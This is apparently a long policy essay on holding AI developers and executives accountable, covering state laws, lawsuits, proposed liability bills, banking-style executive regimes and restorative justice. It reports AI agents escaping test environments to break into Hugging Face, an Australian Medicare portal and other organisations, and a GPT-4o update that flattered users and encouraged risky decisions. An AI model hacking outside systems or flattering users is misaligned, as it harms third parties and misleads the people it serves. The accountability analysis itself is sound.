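Some pressures encourage developers to keep their frameworks specific. A company must publish any material change to its framework with a justification within 30 days, so journalists and rivals will notice if it deletes a promise. Customers and recruits may prefer a company with a detailed policy, and developers that want to weaken their frameworks might worry about looking worse than their competitors in published ratings. But these pressures existed before the law, while the fine is new and applies only to specific promises.

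The best remedy is a minimum standard that applies whatever the company writes, such as New York's original ban on deploying a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The ban would have given developers a reason to write a good framework, because following a detailed plan would have helped them show that the remaining risk was reasonable. But judges would have had little precedent for deciding what counts as unreasonable. New York's amended requirement to give detail is weaker, but it at least makes vagueness risky.

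### OpenAI's two frameworks

In an early test of California's SB 53, the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had broken the law with its newly released model, GPT-5.3-Codex. It was the first model OpenAI had treated as High in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. According to the Midas Project, the framework required safeguards against such a model acting against its developer's intentions, and OpenAI released it without them.

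OpenAI replied that it had complied, according to Fortune. It said the safeguards were required only if a model combined High cybersecurity ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. Its tests suggested that the model lacked this autonomy. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and the tests were only proxies because it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

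OpenAI's reading may well be what its staff meant when they wrote the framework. But the company wrote the sentence, designed the tests and interpreted both. The Midas Project would have had nothing to complain about if the sentence had been vaguer, so OpenAI could avoid another complaint by using vaguer wording.

That dispute concerned the Preparedness Framework, which contains OpenAI's thresholds and safeguards. OpenAI wrote a separate document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to meet its legal obligations. If SB 53 covers only that document, the company could break a promise in the Preparedness Framework without violating its statutory duty.

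SB 53's framework requirements may cover OpenAI's voluntary Preparedness Framework as well as the document the company publishes to comply with the law. The act defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", which describes the Preparedness Framework quite well. OpenAI could answer that the definition refers only to the compliance document, and courts have not settled the question. The act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, including statements outside the official framework. A company that never meant to keep a promise in its voluntary policy could therefore still break the law, although one that made the promise reasonably and in good faith would have a defence.

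There is a decent argument for keeping the legal framework separate from the Preparedness Framework. If every sentence of the Preparedness Framework could lead to a fine, OpenAI's lawyers would probably remove the most ambitious ones. A modest legal framework might therefore protect a more demanding voluntary one. The drawback is that the state may have the most trouble enforcing the promises most worth enforcing, and OpenAI's leaders can change them without justifying the change under SB 53.

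### California's suit against OpenAI

When California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, it relied on older and broader laws. Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's public nuisance law and its Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. Bonta accuses OpenAI of misleading consumers and argues that the company's testing endangers anyone whose computers are connected to the internet.

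SB 53 lets the attorney general recover fines but has no provision for him to seek an order changing how a developer works. Under the older laws, he can ask a judge to make OpenAI test its models safely. He doesn't need to show that anyone was injured or that OpenAI broke a particular sentence of its framework, although he does accuse it of failing to follow its own internal policies.

According to Bonta's complaint, OpenAI admitted to losing control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) cautions that these are cases the company reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation by answering subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. If he is right, OpenAI's responses illustrate why a state might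 want auditors.

He wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices, make it return money it gained unlawfully, take away profits from the alleged misconduct and impose penalties of $2,500 per defendant for each violation. The total penalty depends on how the judge counts violations. If each of 80 incidents were one violation by both defendants, the total would be $400,000. If each person misled by a safety promise were a separate violation, and a million people were misled, the total would be $5 billion. California courts have sometimes counted by the number of people misled, so the total could be much more than $400,000.

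The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation, the company it oversees (OpenAI Group PBC), and 100 unidentified "Does" whom the state can name later. The suit does not name Sam Altman or any other executive, but executives who knowingly defy a court order against their company can be held in contempt.

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, instead sued both OpenAI and Altman over harm to ChatGPT users, and alleges that they ignored safety warnings from inside and outside the company (Florida Attorney General, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). The difference may be partly because it is easier to connect a chief executive to a claim that he personally misled customers than to a claim about how engineers built a test environment.

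OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit seemed to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Associated Press, 2026) also reports his defence that OpenAI has published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with the attorney general. His point about other labs is partly fair, since Anthropic's models have also broken into outside organisations during testing, but it does not rebut the claim that OpenAI told the public its testing was under strict control.

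The case has barely begun, and no court has ruled on the allegations. In his weekly newsletter on 22 November, Bonta accused OpenAI of having "disregarded red flags" (The News International, *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). If his lawyers obtain internal messages that support the accusation, shareholders may be able to use some of them in a Delaware oversight claim.

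### Proposals in Congress

Congress has not passed a comparable law. Much of the argument in Washington has been about whether states should be allowed to regulate AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and his administration has since pressed Congress for a single national law.

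Agencies in California and New York can accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting standard in place of their own if the federal standard is at least as strict. California's SB 53 also does not apply where federal law overrides it. A federal law with weaker duties could leave the public less protected than it is now. A developer that supports national regulation may have in mind a law at least as strict as the state laws or a weaker one.

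Several senators have proposed duties that do not depend on what a company has promised:

- Marsha Blackburn's draft for a national AI law would impose a duty of care, meaning that developers would have to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm to users.
- The AI LEAD Act, from Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would let people sue over harm from carelessly designed AI systems.
- The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would make developers submit advanced models to a federal testing programme, with fines of at least $1 million a day for those that deployed them without complying.

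A duty of care would largely fix the problem with thin frameworks, because a company could not lower the standard by promising less. A vague policy might even count as evidence of carelessness. Companies dislike the idea because they would often learn what "reasonable" meant only after something had gone wrong. Blackburn's version protects users but not bystanders such as Hugging Face, which OpenAI's models attacked.

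The federal testing programme would act earlier, before release, but it would depend on government staff who could understand the models. It would also miss some dangers unless it covered internal use, because the models that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing. All these proposals put the main duty on the company, while a separate bill from Senators Hawley and Chris Murphy is aimed at executives.

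## Personal penalties for named executives

Company fines fall mainly on shareholders. Each of Anthropic's founders owned a little over 1% of the company when its shares began trading, a holding then worth about $27 billion. If the European Union imposed its maximum fine on Anthropic, about $2 billion, a founder with that stake would bear about $27 million, or 0.1% of the holding's value. The fine might also come years after the release, when the person who approved it had already sold their shares and left.

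Giorgos Tsetis (2026), in *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change*, calls such fines "just another line item". Tsetis co-founded the hair supplement company Nutrafol and invests in Anthropic and xAI. He points out that an executive who misstates revenue to investors can be personally responsible, while one who exposes the public to a dangerous system risks nothing personally. He writes that "personal exposure makes you worry about what isn't on the list", and that at Nutrafol it gave him a reason to make sure bad news reached him early.

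The strongest argument for personal penalties is that prison and industry bans affect even very rich executives. A fine that would ruin an ordinary manager has little effect on a billionaire, but a billionaire sentenced to a year in prison loses that year, and one banned from the industry loses the job. Shareholders and insurers also cannot serve a prison sentence on an executive's behalf.

In a column for Common Dreams, the economist Dean Baker argues that AI executives should fear prison because "incentives matter". He compares them to drunk drivers, whom we jail because they greatly raise the chance of a crash. He expects little from regulators appointed by President Trump, but thinks state prosecutors could use existing laws. The analogy supports using prison as a deterrent, but guilt would be harder to prove for an executive than for a drunk driver, because police can measure blood alcohol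 against a legal limit and there is no equivalent number for a model release.

### What the AI Agent Accountability Act would do

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, want to extend the federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, to companies whose AI agents break into computers. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate hearing that if you replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on the Hugging Face breach, they would read like an indictment containing a confession. However, no employee broke in, and prosecutors must show that the defendant knew at the time the facts that made the access unauthorized, as Johnson (2026) explains in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*. Leonard Bailey, who formerly ran a cybersecurity unit at the Justice Department, told Johnson he would not consider a charge under the present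 statute.

Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who advises on AI governance, told Johnson that the first company whose agents hacked someone could plead ignorance, but that nobody could after the second or third incident. That seems right as a moral judgment. But a defence lawyer would reply that knowing agents sometimes escape is different from knowing that one is currently inside a particular company's servers.

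The bill would get round the problem by changing what prosecutors have to prove. MeriTalk describes separate rules for two groups:

- **Operators**, who run an agent, would be liable if they knowingly ran one that recklessly caused hacking damage or loss.
- **Developers**, who build it, would be criminally and civilly liable if they failed to implement reasonable safeguards against hacking when they knew, or had reason to know, that the agent could hack.

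The federal attorney general and state attorneys general could also sue to stop either group from committing, attempting or conspiring to commit a hacking offence. The bill covers only hacking, so it would not apply to a model that helped a user make a pathogen.

The wording on operators is odd, because recklessness normally means that a person ignored a serious risk they saw, and software has no state of mind in law. Hawley probably means that the operator must be reckless. In a newspaper article two days before the announcement, quoted by MeriTalk, he wrote that he would make users liable "when they deploy the agents in a reckless way". He also wrote that prosecutors could charge companies that know their agents are capable of crimes. The announced version adds "had reason to know", which is close to ordinary carelessness and a low standard for a crime.

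OpenAI was both developer and operator in the Hugging Face breach. It had treated a model as High in cybersecurity as early as February 2026, so it could hardly deny knowing that its models could hack. The main question in a trial under the bill would be whether the test environment was a reasonable safeguard. OpenAI's own capability tests would be part of the evidence against it, which could tempt other developers to test less. The bill's words "had reason to know" reduce that temptation, since a company could not avoid liability by choosing not to test.

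### Would executives go to prison?

Murphy says the bill would force the heads of big AI companies to "develop responsibly or face prison time". That is true only if prosecutors can convict the executives themselves. The summary of the bill names operators and developers but lists no separate offence for their officers, and Hawley wrote in his article of making "the corporations liable".

The existing hacking law applies to individuals as well as firms. Prosecutors could charge a chief executive who personally ran an agent, and perhaps one who refused to pay for safeguards that staff had requested. In the second case, they would probably have to argue that the executive helped the company commit its offence. Aiding a federal crime generally requires intending that the crime happen, a requirement that fits poorly with an offence of failing to take precautions.

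Congress addressed this problem in the Clean Water Act, which defines the people it can punish to include "any responsible corporate officer". The senators could add a similar phrase if they want what Murphy promised. Without it, the bill is mainly about corporate liability, and an employee who carelessly releases an agent might be easier to prosecute than the chief executive of the company that built it.

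Business customers would also have reason to worry. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) notes that one of the largest AI providers now states in its terms that customers are "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Such a contract can shift the cost of a lawsuit but cannot stop a prosecutor from charging the developer.

Hawley and Murphy announced the bill on 1 October 2026, according to the news release carried by Targeted News Service. On 9 November Dickinson Wright was still discussing what would happen "if it passes". Its prospects look poor. A Senate hearing on 30 September ended without agreement on next steps, as Krishnan (2026) reports in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes Hawley as at odds with much of his party and the White House. His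 fellow Republican Joni Ernst was more worried at the hearing about falling behind China.

### Britain's senior managers regime

Since 2016, British banks have had to name the person responsible for each major part of their business. After the 2008 financial crisis, a parliamentary commission complained that senior bankers had escaped responsibility by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. Parliament responded with the senior managers regime, which the Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority enforce.

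A bank must get the regulators' approval before it appoints someone to a senior role, such as chief executive, chief risk officer or chair of the board's risk committee. Each application includes a statement of responsibilities, a short document that sets out what the person will manage. The regulators also publish a list of responsibilities that every large bank must assign, and they normally expect one person to hold each. The bank keeps a map showing how the statements fit together, so that it can find gaps between jobs before they cause problems. When one manager replaces another, the bank must take reasonable steps to tell the new manager what they need to know for the job, including any unresolved problems.

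To punish a manager for the firm's failure in his or her area, the regulator must prove that:

- the firm broke a regulatory requirement;
- the manager was responsible for the activity in which this happened;
- the manager did not take the steps that a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent or stop it.

Parliament first planned to make managers prove that they had taken reasonable steps. The government dropped that rule before it took effect, so the regulator must now prove that they did not. To judge what was reasonable, the Financial Conduct Authority considers what the manager knew or ought to have known, whether they delegated to a suitable person and kept checking, and how they responded to warnings. It is supposed to judge the decision by the circumstances at the time.

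The regulators can also punish a manager for breaking personal conduct rules, such as the duty to act with due skill, care and diligence, even if the firm has broken no rule. In 2018 they fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, about £642,000 for breaching that duty when he tried to identify a whistleblower.

In either case the manager can face an unlimited fine and a ban from the industry. The bank is not allowed to pay the fine for the manager. A prison sentence, of up to seven years, is possible only under a much narrower offence, which applies to a senior manager whose reckless decision causes a bank to fail.

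A manager who delegates well and follows up can therefore avoid a penalty even after a disaster. The regime is still stricter than Delaware's duty of oversight, which managers breach only by acting in bad faith. A regulator, rather than shareholders, brings the cases.

### Executives who must sign

The US took a different approach with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. The Act requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a public company to certify every quarterly and annual report, in wording that regulators prescribe and the officers may not soften. They state that they have read the report, that to their knowledge it contains no material falsehood, and that the accounts fairly present the company's finances. They also take responsibility for the controls that bring them information, and state that they have told the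 auditors and the board's audit committee about serious weaknesses in those controls and any fraud by managers.

An officer who signs a criminal version of this certificate knowing that the report is wrong can face up to 10 years in prison and a $1 million fine. If the officer does so willfully, the maximum rises to 20 years and $5 million. An honest mistake is not a crime, but an officer who has sworn that a system exists to keep him or her informed will find it harder to claim ignorance.

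Facebook's 2019 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission applied the same idea to privacy. The company paid $5 billion for misleading users about their control over their data and breaking an earlier order. Its share price rose on news of the penalty, which seems to support Tsetis's argument. The settlement also requires Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, to certify every quarter that Facebook is following the required privacy programme, and every year that it is complying with the whole order. Its privacy compliance officers must certify the same things separately. Anyone who signs a false certificate risks civil and criminal penalties.

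The order also includes requirements meant to make the signed certifications meaningful. Facebook must review the privacy risks of each new or changed product before launch and record its decision. Only an independent committee of the board can remove the compliance officers, so Zuckerberg cannot fire one who refuses to sign. The company must document any incident in which the data of 500 or more users is compromised and report it within 30 days.

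A frontier developer could adopt most of the Facebook settlement's terms by replacing "privacy" with "safety". The protection against dismissal would be especially useful to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, because the company's safety policy gives that officer none. But two of the five FTC commissioners voted against the settlement, and one of them, Rohit Chopra, objected that it shielded executives from liability for past conduct.

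### Conviction without knowledge

Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, an American court can convict an executive who did not know about the offence. In 1971 inspectors found rats in a Baltimore warehouse belonging to Acme Markets, a grocery chain with about 36,000 employees. They found more signs of rodents the following March. Prosecutors charged the company and its president, John Park, who worked in Philadelphia. Park said he had relied on dependable subordinates. A jury convicted him, and the judge fined him $250.

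In *United States v. Park* (1975) the Supreme Court upheld the conviction. Prosecutors need to show only that a violation occurred, that the officer's position gave him the authority to prevent or promptly correct it, and that he failed to do so. The officer has a defence if he was powerless to do either, or if he exercised extraordinary care and still could not have prevented the violation. He cannot defend himself by saying he trusted a deputy who had already failed.

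A first offence carries up to a year in prison. Austin and Peter DeCoster, who ran an Iowa egg company, were each sentenced to three months after its eggs caused a salmonella outbreak in 2010. The government accepted it had no evidence that they knew the eggs were contaminated.

The same act covers dietary supplements, so this is presumably the law that kept Tsetis awake. It suits food better than frontier AI. A president who spends enough money can keep rats out of a warehouse, but nobody yet knows how to guarantee that a capable agent will never misbehave. Under a rule modelled on Park's case, courts would therefore either convict executives for failures they could not have prevented or acquit nearly all of them as powerless. Such a rule would be fairer for simple duties, such as reporting an incident on time.

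| Arrangement | Who answers | What the authorities must prove | Heaviest personal penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| British senior managers regime | Managers approved by the regulators | The firm broke a rule in the manager's area and the manager did not take reasonable steps, or the manager broke a personal conduct rule | Unlimited fine and a ban; prison only for recklessly causing a bank to fail |
| Sarbanes-Oxley certificates | Chief executive and chief financial officer | The officer knew that the report was wrong | 20 years in prison and a $5 million fine |
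| Facebook's 2019 order | Chief executive and privacy compliance officers | The certificate was false and, for a crime, the signer knew it | Civil penalties; prison for lying to the government |
| Food and drug law | Any officer with authority over the problem | A violation that the officer had the power to prevent or correct | One year in prison for a first offence |

### A statement of responsibilities for one release

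A British statement covers a manager's whole job, but a developer could write one for each major release. The example below is for Model M, a fictional agent that can use a customer's computers and that the developer wants to sell to businesses.

> The chief executive is responsible for the decision to release Model M to business customers. Before deciding, the chief executive will read the full test report, the log of incidents during training and the safety officer's written opinion. If the safety officer objects, the chief executive will not release the model until the board's safety committee has received the objection and voted on it.

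> The **head of research** is responsible for the security of the environments in which the company trains and tests Model M, and will tell the safety officer within 24 hours if the model acts outside them. The head of research will also confirm in writing that the tested version is the one customers will receive, and will list every planned test that the team shortened or skipped.

> The safety officer is responsible for judging whether Model M's safeguards meet the company's safety framework, and for stating how confident that judgment is. The officer will send the board's safety committee all incident reports each month after release, and may suspend access to the model for up to 72 hours without anyone's permission.

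Suppose a customer's agent breaks into a hospital network six weeks after the release, using a method the model had already used in an escape during training. If the head of research never reported that escape, or the safety officer received the report but left it out of the written opinion, that person has to explain why. If both did their jobs and the chief executive released the model over an objection, after the committee had voted for release, an investigator would want to know what the chief executive told the committee. If no one had seen anything like it, perhaps nobody failed, though the company may still have to pay the hospital.

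Drafting a statement brings out gaps like the one in this example, where none of the three people is responsible for how much time and money the company allowed for testing. A chief executive who set an impossible deadline could blame the head of research for skipping tests, so the deadline belongs in the chief executive's paragraph. Separating the jobs also matters. When Jared Kaplan was both Anthropic's chief science officer and its Responsible Scaling Officer, he would arguably have signed two of the three paragraphs.

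### Applying these designs to AI developers

California's SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener, would have required an AI developer's chief technology officer, or someone more senior, to sign an annual statement on the company's compliance with the bill. In an early draft, the statement was to be signed under penalty of perjury. Wiener replaced the criminal penalty with civil ones after the industry objected, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. SB 53, which California passed a year later, requires no such signature.

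Britain has already adapted parts of its approach to regulating banks for technology companies. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, the communications regulator, Ofcom, can require a company to name a senior manager responsible for answering its demands for information. A named manager who fails to take all reasonable steps to prevent certain offences, such as giving Ofcom false answers, can be imprisoned for up to two years. Because the duty concerns honesty with the regulator, a court can assess whether it was breached without deciding whether the product was safe.

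Tsetis wants penalties for leaders who knowingly release seriously risky systems, underfund their safety teams, ignore those teams' warnings or hide problems. He does not say whether the penalties should be civil or criminal. Some experts Johnson interviewed would instead have the Federal Trade Commission treat unauthorized hacking by agents as an unfair or deceptive practice. That could lead to an order like Facebook's without a new statute, but only for companies the commission had already investigated.

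The main objection is that no one has settled what reasonable steps are. A bank manager can consult decades of rules on capital, lending and money laundering, while a safety officer has only company frameworks that change several times a year and tests whose results experts cannot confidently interpret. British regulators cannot hold a manager responsible for a firm's failure unless the firm has broken a rule, and few rules apply to frontier developers. California's most important rule requires a company to follow a framework it wrote itself. A senior managers regime built on that rule would give each executive a personal reason to keep the framework vague. Britain's conduct rules avoid this problem because they bind managers directly, but a regulator would still have to decide what due care means for someone releasing a frontier model.

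Hawley's bill has the same difficulty, because developers would have to guess what a jury would consider "reasonable safeguards". Legal experts at a panel described in *Panel* (Keith, 2026) warned against assuming that a developer had criminal intent simply because its agent broke the law, but noted that some statutes allow liability for recklessness.

Supporters can reply that standards often develop because somebody has to apply them. British regulators issued guidance when the banking regime began, before they had decided cases to draw on, and an AI regulator could do the same. Many of the steps are also not technical. A judge does not need to understand a model to ask whether the chief executive read the safety officer's opinion, gave the testers the time they had requested or told the board about an escape. The European Code of Practice already describes roles for executives that a regulator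 could use as a starting point.

This reply works for neglect and concealment but not for the hardest decisions. If a chief executive reads everything, consults everyone and releases a model whose safeguards turn out to be inadequate, a court would have little basis to find that a reasonable executive would have waited. A new regime could sensibly begin with signed statements, protection for safety officers who refuse to sign, and bans for executives who ignored or hid warnings, reserving prison for lies to regulators and conscious recklessness. It would also need a few rules that companies cannot write for themselves, such as a ban on releasing a model before the board has received a complete log of the model's escapes.

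## Answering to the people harmed by a release

Prosecutors could jail an executive for a reckless release and still leave the people it hurt without an explanation or help with medical bills. Restorative accountability starts with what those people need. Howard Zehr, an American criminologist, ran an early programme in Elkhart, Indiana, that brought victims and offenders together. He explained the thinking behind it in *Changing Lenses* (1990) and *The Little Book of Restorative Justice* (2002).

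A criminal court, as Zehr describes it, asks which law someone broke, who did it and what they deserve. He would ask who has been hurt, what they need, and whose obligation it is to meet those needs. In his experience victims tend to need:

- real answers about what happened and why, which trials and settlements often fail to provide;
- a chance to tell their story, preferably to the person who harmed them;
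- some control over what happens next;
- repayment, or another clear sign that they were not to blame.

Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher and former airline pilot, applied the same questions to workplaces in later editions of his book *Just Culture*. He worries that just culture, as most organisations practise it, requires someone, usually a manager, to decide whether a mistake was honest or reckless. He would rather everyone involved give their account of what happened. He also counts the employee who made the mistake among the people who may be hurt, and considers the employer partly responsible for helping that employee.

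Decent evidence suggests that such meetings help when both sides want them. Strang, Sherman and colleagues reviewed ten randomised trials in 2013 and found that victims who met the offender were more satisfied with how the authorities handled their case, and that offenders reoffended somewhat less. But everyone in those trials had agreed in advance to take part, and the offences were mostly ordinary crimes, so the trials are weak evidence about meetings with a chief executive who does not want to attend.

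### When the person answering runs the company

Zehr's programme dealt largely with burglars. A young burglar usually has little money and no control over the evidence, and he participates partly because a court is supervising him. The victim often has the support of the police, the judge and the neighbours.

The executive's company holds the test results, the internal messages and the records of what the model did, so victims may not know enough to ask the right questions. Before they meet the executive, they need those documents, time to read them and someone independent to explain them.

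A large AI company can easily afford years of medical care for the people it has harmed, which makes repair easier. But it can also pay for the facilitator, the venue and the victims' silence. The company should hand over the money for the process at the start to someone it cannot dismiss, and should not ask anyone to sign a confidentiality agreement in exchange for an apology.

Promises about the future are also harder to keep. An executive who promises better testing has to change how thousands of employees work, under pressure from rivals, and may leave before the next release, while a burglar who promises to stop only has to control himself. The company therefore has to make the promise, through someone with the authority to hold back a model, and outsiders have to check that the company keeps it.

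An executive can owe all this without being at fault, as a successor does. Attending is therefore not an admission of fault, so executives should find it somewhat easier to attend.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began sending users an update of GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April 2025. The new version flattered people, reinforced their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday OpenAI knew there was a problem, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

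OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, came out on 29 April. OpenAI wrote that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and "fell short", but it did not mention any pre-launch warnings until three days later, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI refines a model by having it write answers, scoring them with several "reward signals", and adjusting the model to produce more of what scores well. For this update, it added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes like agreement, so the new signal probably rewarded flattery, and OpenAI believes it weakened the main signal that had limited flattery. Changes to the model's memory and training data may have contributed. Each change had looked like an improvement when OpenAI tested it separately.

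Before the launch, automated tests of the combined model generally looked good. Experienced staff also talked to it, in what the company informally calls "vibe checks", and some reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not explicitly identify the problem as sycophancy, the usual term for this kind of flattery, and some were more concerned about tone and style. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, OpenAI had told testers to focus on tone and style without giving explicit instructions about sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on emotional reliance, but its release checks included no test for sycophancy. It then gave the model to a small number of users to compare with the old one, and they seemed to like it.

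OpenAI's test results were good, but a few staff testers felt the model was "slightly off". The company launched it because the test users liked it, and later described this as "the wrong call". Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was putting the automated tests and user trials ahead of the staff's judgment. That is a little harsh, since "slightly off" is a weak reason to hold back a model that people like. A better criticism is that OpenAI does not report that anyone went back to ask the testers what felt off.

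OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when user trials look good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. It had not announced the April update because it expected the effects to be subtle, so it promised to announce even small updates and explain their known limitations.

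These are sensible changes, and few companies explain a mistake in this much detail. But OpenAI did not say in either account whether the update had hurt anyone, or offer anything to people it might have hurt. It also wrote "we" throughout, so readers never learn who approved the launch.

### What a restorative process would have added

Suppose a woman with bipolar disorder told the updated model that she had stopped taking her medication, it congratulated her, and she then became ill and lost her job. OpenAI's promises would help protect the next person in her position, but she would still have no job and might not know that the reply came from a faulty version.

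OpenAI would have had to find people like her. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so if the update seriously harmed one user in 100,000, that would be up to 5,000 people. The company could have shown a notice to anyone who had used the updated model, explaining the fault and asking people to come forward if it had affected them or a relative. This would have avoided searching everyone's conversations for signs of illness, which would be disturbing.

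A facilitator whom OpenAI could not dismiss would then choose perhaps 20 people to meet the company, including harmed users, relatives, and a psychiatrist or crisis-line worker who had seen the effects. OpenAI would send whoever approved the launch and someone with authority over the next launch. The testers could come if they wanted to. They might also need something from the company, such as an assurance that managers would take their next warning more seriously.

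Before the meeting, OpenAI would disclose:

- who approved the launch;
- what the testers wrote, in their own words;
- how many people took part in the user trial, and what the company measured;
- whether anyone expected the update to make people use ChatGPT more;
- roughly how often the updated model had encouraged something dangerous, based on a sample with names and personal details removed.

The fourth item is the most relevant to motive. OpenAI blamed short-term feedback, and a reader could reasonably wonder whether short-term growth played a part. If it did not, the documents would help the company.

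The woman in the example might ask for treatment costs, a letter to her former employer and a way to report dangerous replies to someone who can act on them. Other participants might want a say in future updates. In an OpenAI forum thread, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, one user asked for a simple log of changes and the option to defer or decline an update. OpenAI partly met the first request by promising to announce updates. It could have met the second by keeping the old version available for a few weeks whenever it changed a model's personality, unless the old version was dangerous.

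Another user in the same thread complained that "There's no accountability". A check after six months would partly fix that. Participants could appoint a reviewer to list every warning testers gave about the next few launches and find out what OpenAI did about each one. The company's promise to block launches over such warnings is unusually easy to check this way. The Safety and Security Committee could receive the results, but others should see them too, because the committee's members belong to the organisation that made the mistake.

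All this would be excessive for most software faults, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. A smaller version would consist of the notice, a reporting form and one meeting.

### How AI companies have answered so far

OpenAI has since faced harder cases, the first involving the Australian government. In June 2026 one of its internal agents, which staff had asked to research medical spending, broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. The agent had first tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI's security team had documented the break-in by 12 August. The company told the Australian government on 10 September by emailing an address for security tips from the public, where staff did not notice the message until the next afternoon.

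OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that he apologised at the start and told the politicians, "We should have handled our responsibilities better." He said the company had learnt that "it is better to inform, even with partial information", and would now notify victims immediately. He also said it was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025 for other breaches and would monitor training more closely. He supported laws to make reporting compulsory.

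Kwon was right to apologise in person for a specific failure, take questions and describe changes that Australia can partly check through the task force it set up. Sam Altman, who has the final say over releases, declined to attend. The politicians were also imperfect stand-ins for the people affected. OpenAI said its agent saw no personal records, so the harm was mostly to a government agency's security and to public trust in Medicare. The government had a security hole in its portal and took nine days to tell the prime minister's office, which gave ministers their own reasons to keep attention on OpenAI. Much of the timeline came from emails that a minister tabled in November at a senator's request.

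Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents hacked in July, has its own engineers, so it needed less help to ask good questions. It disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out. OpenAI published a technical report in August, and METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, published their own. Independent investigators probably help the victim of a complicated attack more than an apology does.

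Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency. The earliest tests were in April, though Anthropic may have told the organisations before it told the public. One model also published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. The owners of those systems need to hear from Anthropic as much as the three organisations do, but a company could miss them if it checks only which organisations its model targeted.

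### OpenAI's apology to Tumbler Ridge

OpenAI's conduct after a mass shooting in Canada looked fairly restorative for about two months. On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed eight people in the small town of Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at its secondary school, and then herself. OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account the previous June, after its system flagged the account and staff reviewed it, but had not told the police. She had then opened a second account.

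O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister on 26 February. She said the company would report the June account to police if it discovered the account now, because its new criteria allow for users who never spell out the target, means and timing of an attack. She promised further work on those criteria, a direct contact for Canadian police, better referrals to local help and better detection of banned users who return.

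Altman promised the premier, David Eby, and the town's mayor that he would apologise. His letter appeared on 24 April in Tumbler RidgeLines' *OpenAI apologizes to Tumbler Ridge* (2026). He wrote that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement" and that words could never be enough. He did not explain why the company had not alerted police or who had made that decision, and he offered the families nothing specific. A spokesperson declined to add anything, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town OpenAI failed to alert police* (2026). Eby called the letter necessary but "grossly insufficient", according to Narcity's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman 'deeply sorry' over Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

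Cia Edmonds, whose 12-year-old daughter Maya Gebala was shot three times and survived with a catastrophic brain injury, called the apology "empty" and "soulless". CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooting victims’ families suing ChatGPT parent company in California* (2026) quotes her saying that 12 employees had wanted to contact the authorities. She asked how a short phone call could have been so bad for the company's profits. She was asking for information, the need that Zehr puts first.

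The families have mostly had to seek answers in court. Thirty lawsuits from students and staff, announced in September, demand all of OpenAI's internal documents on the decision, damages, and measures to prevent another shooting (Chiang, 2026, *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*). Some suits allege that OpenAI's global affairs team overruled staff who recommended calling the police, which the company denies (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). Eby blamed OpenAI for the new suits, saying it had walked away from mediation. Kwon said the company would "continue to engage in good faith" (The Canadian Press, 2026, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*).

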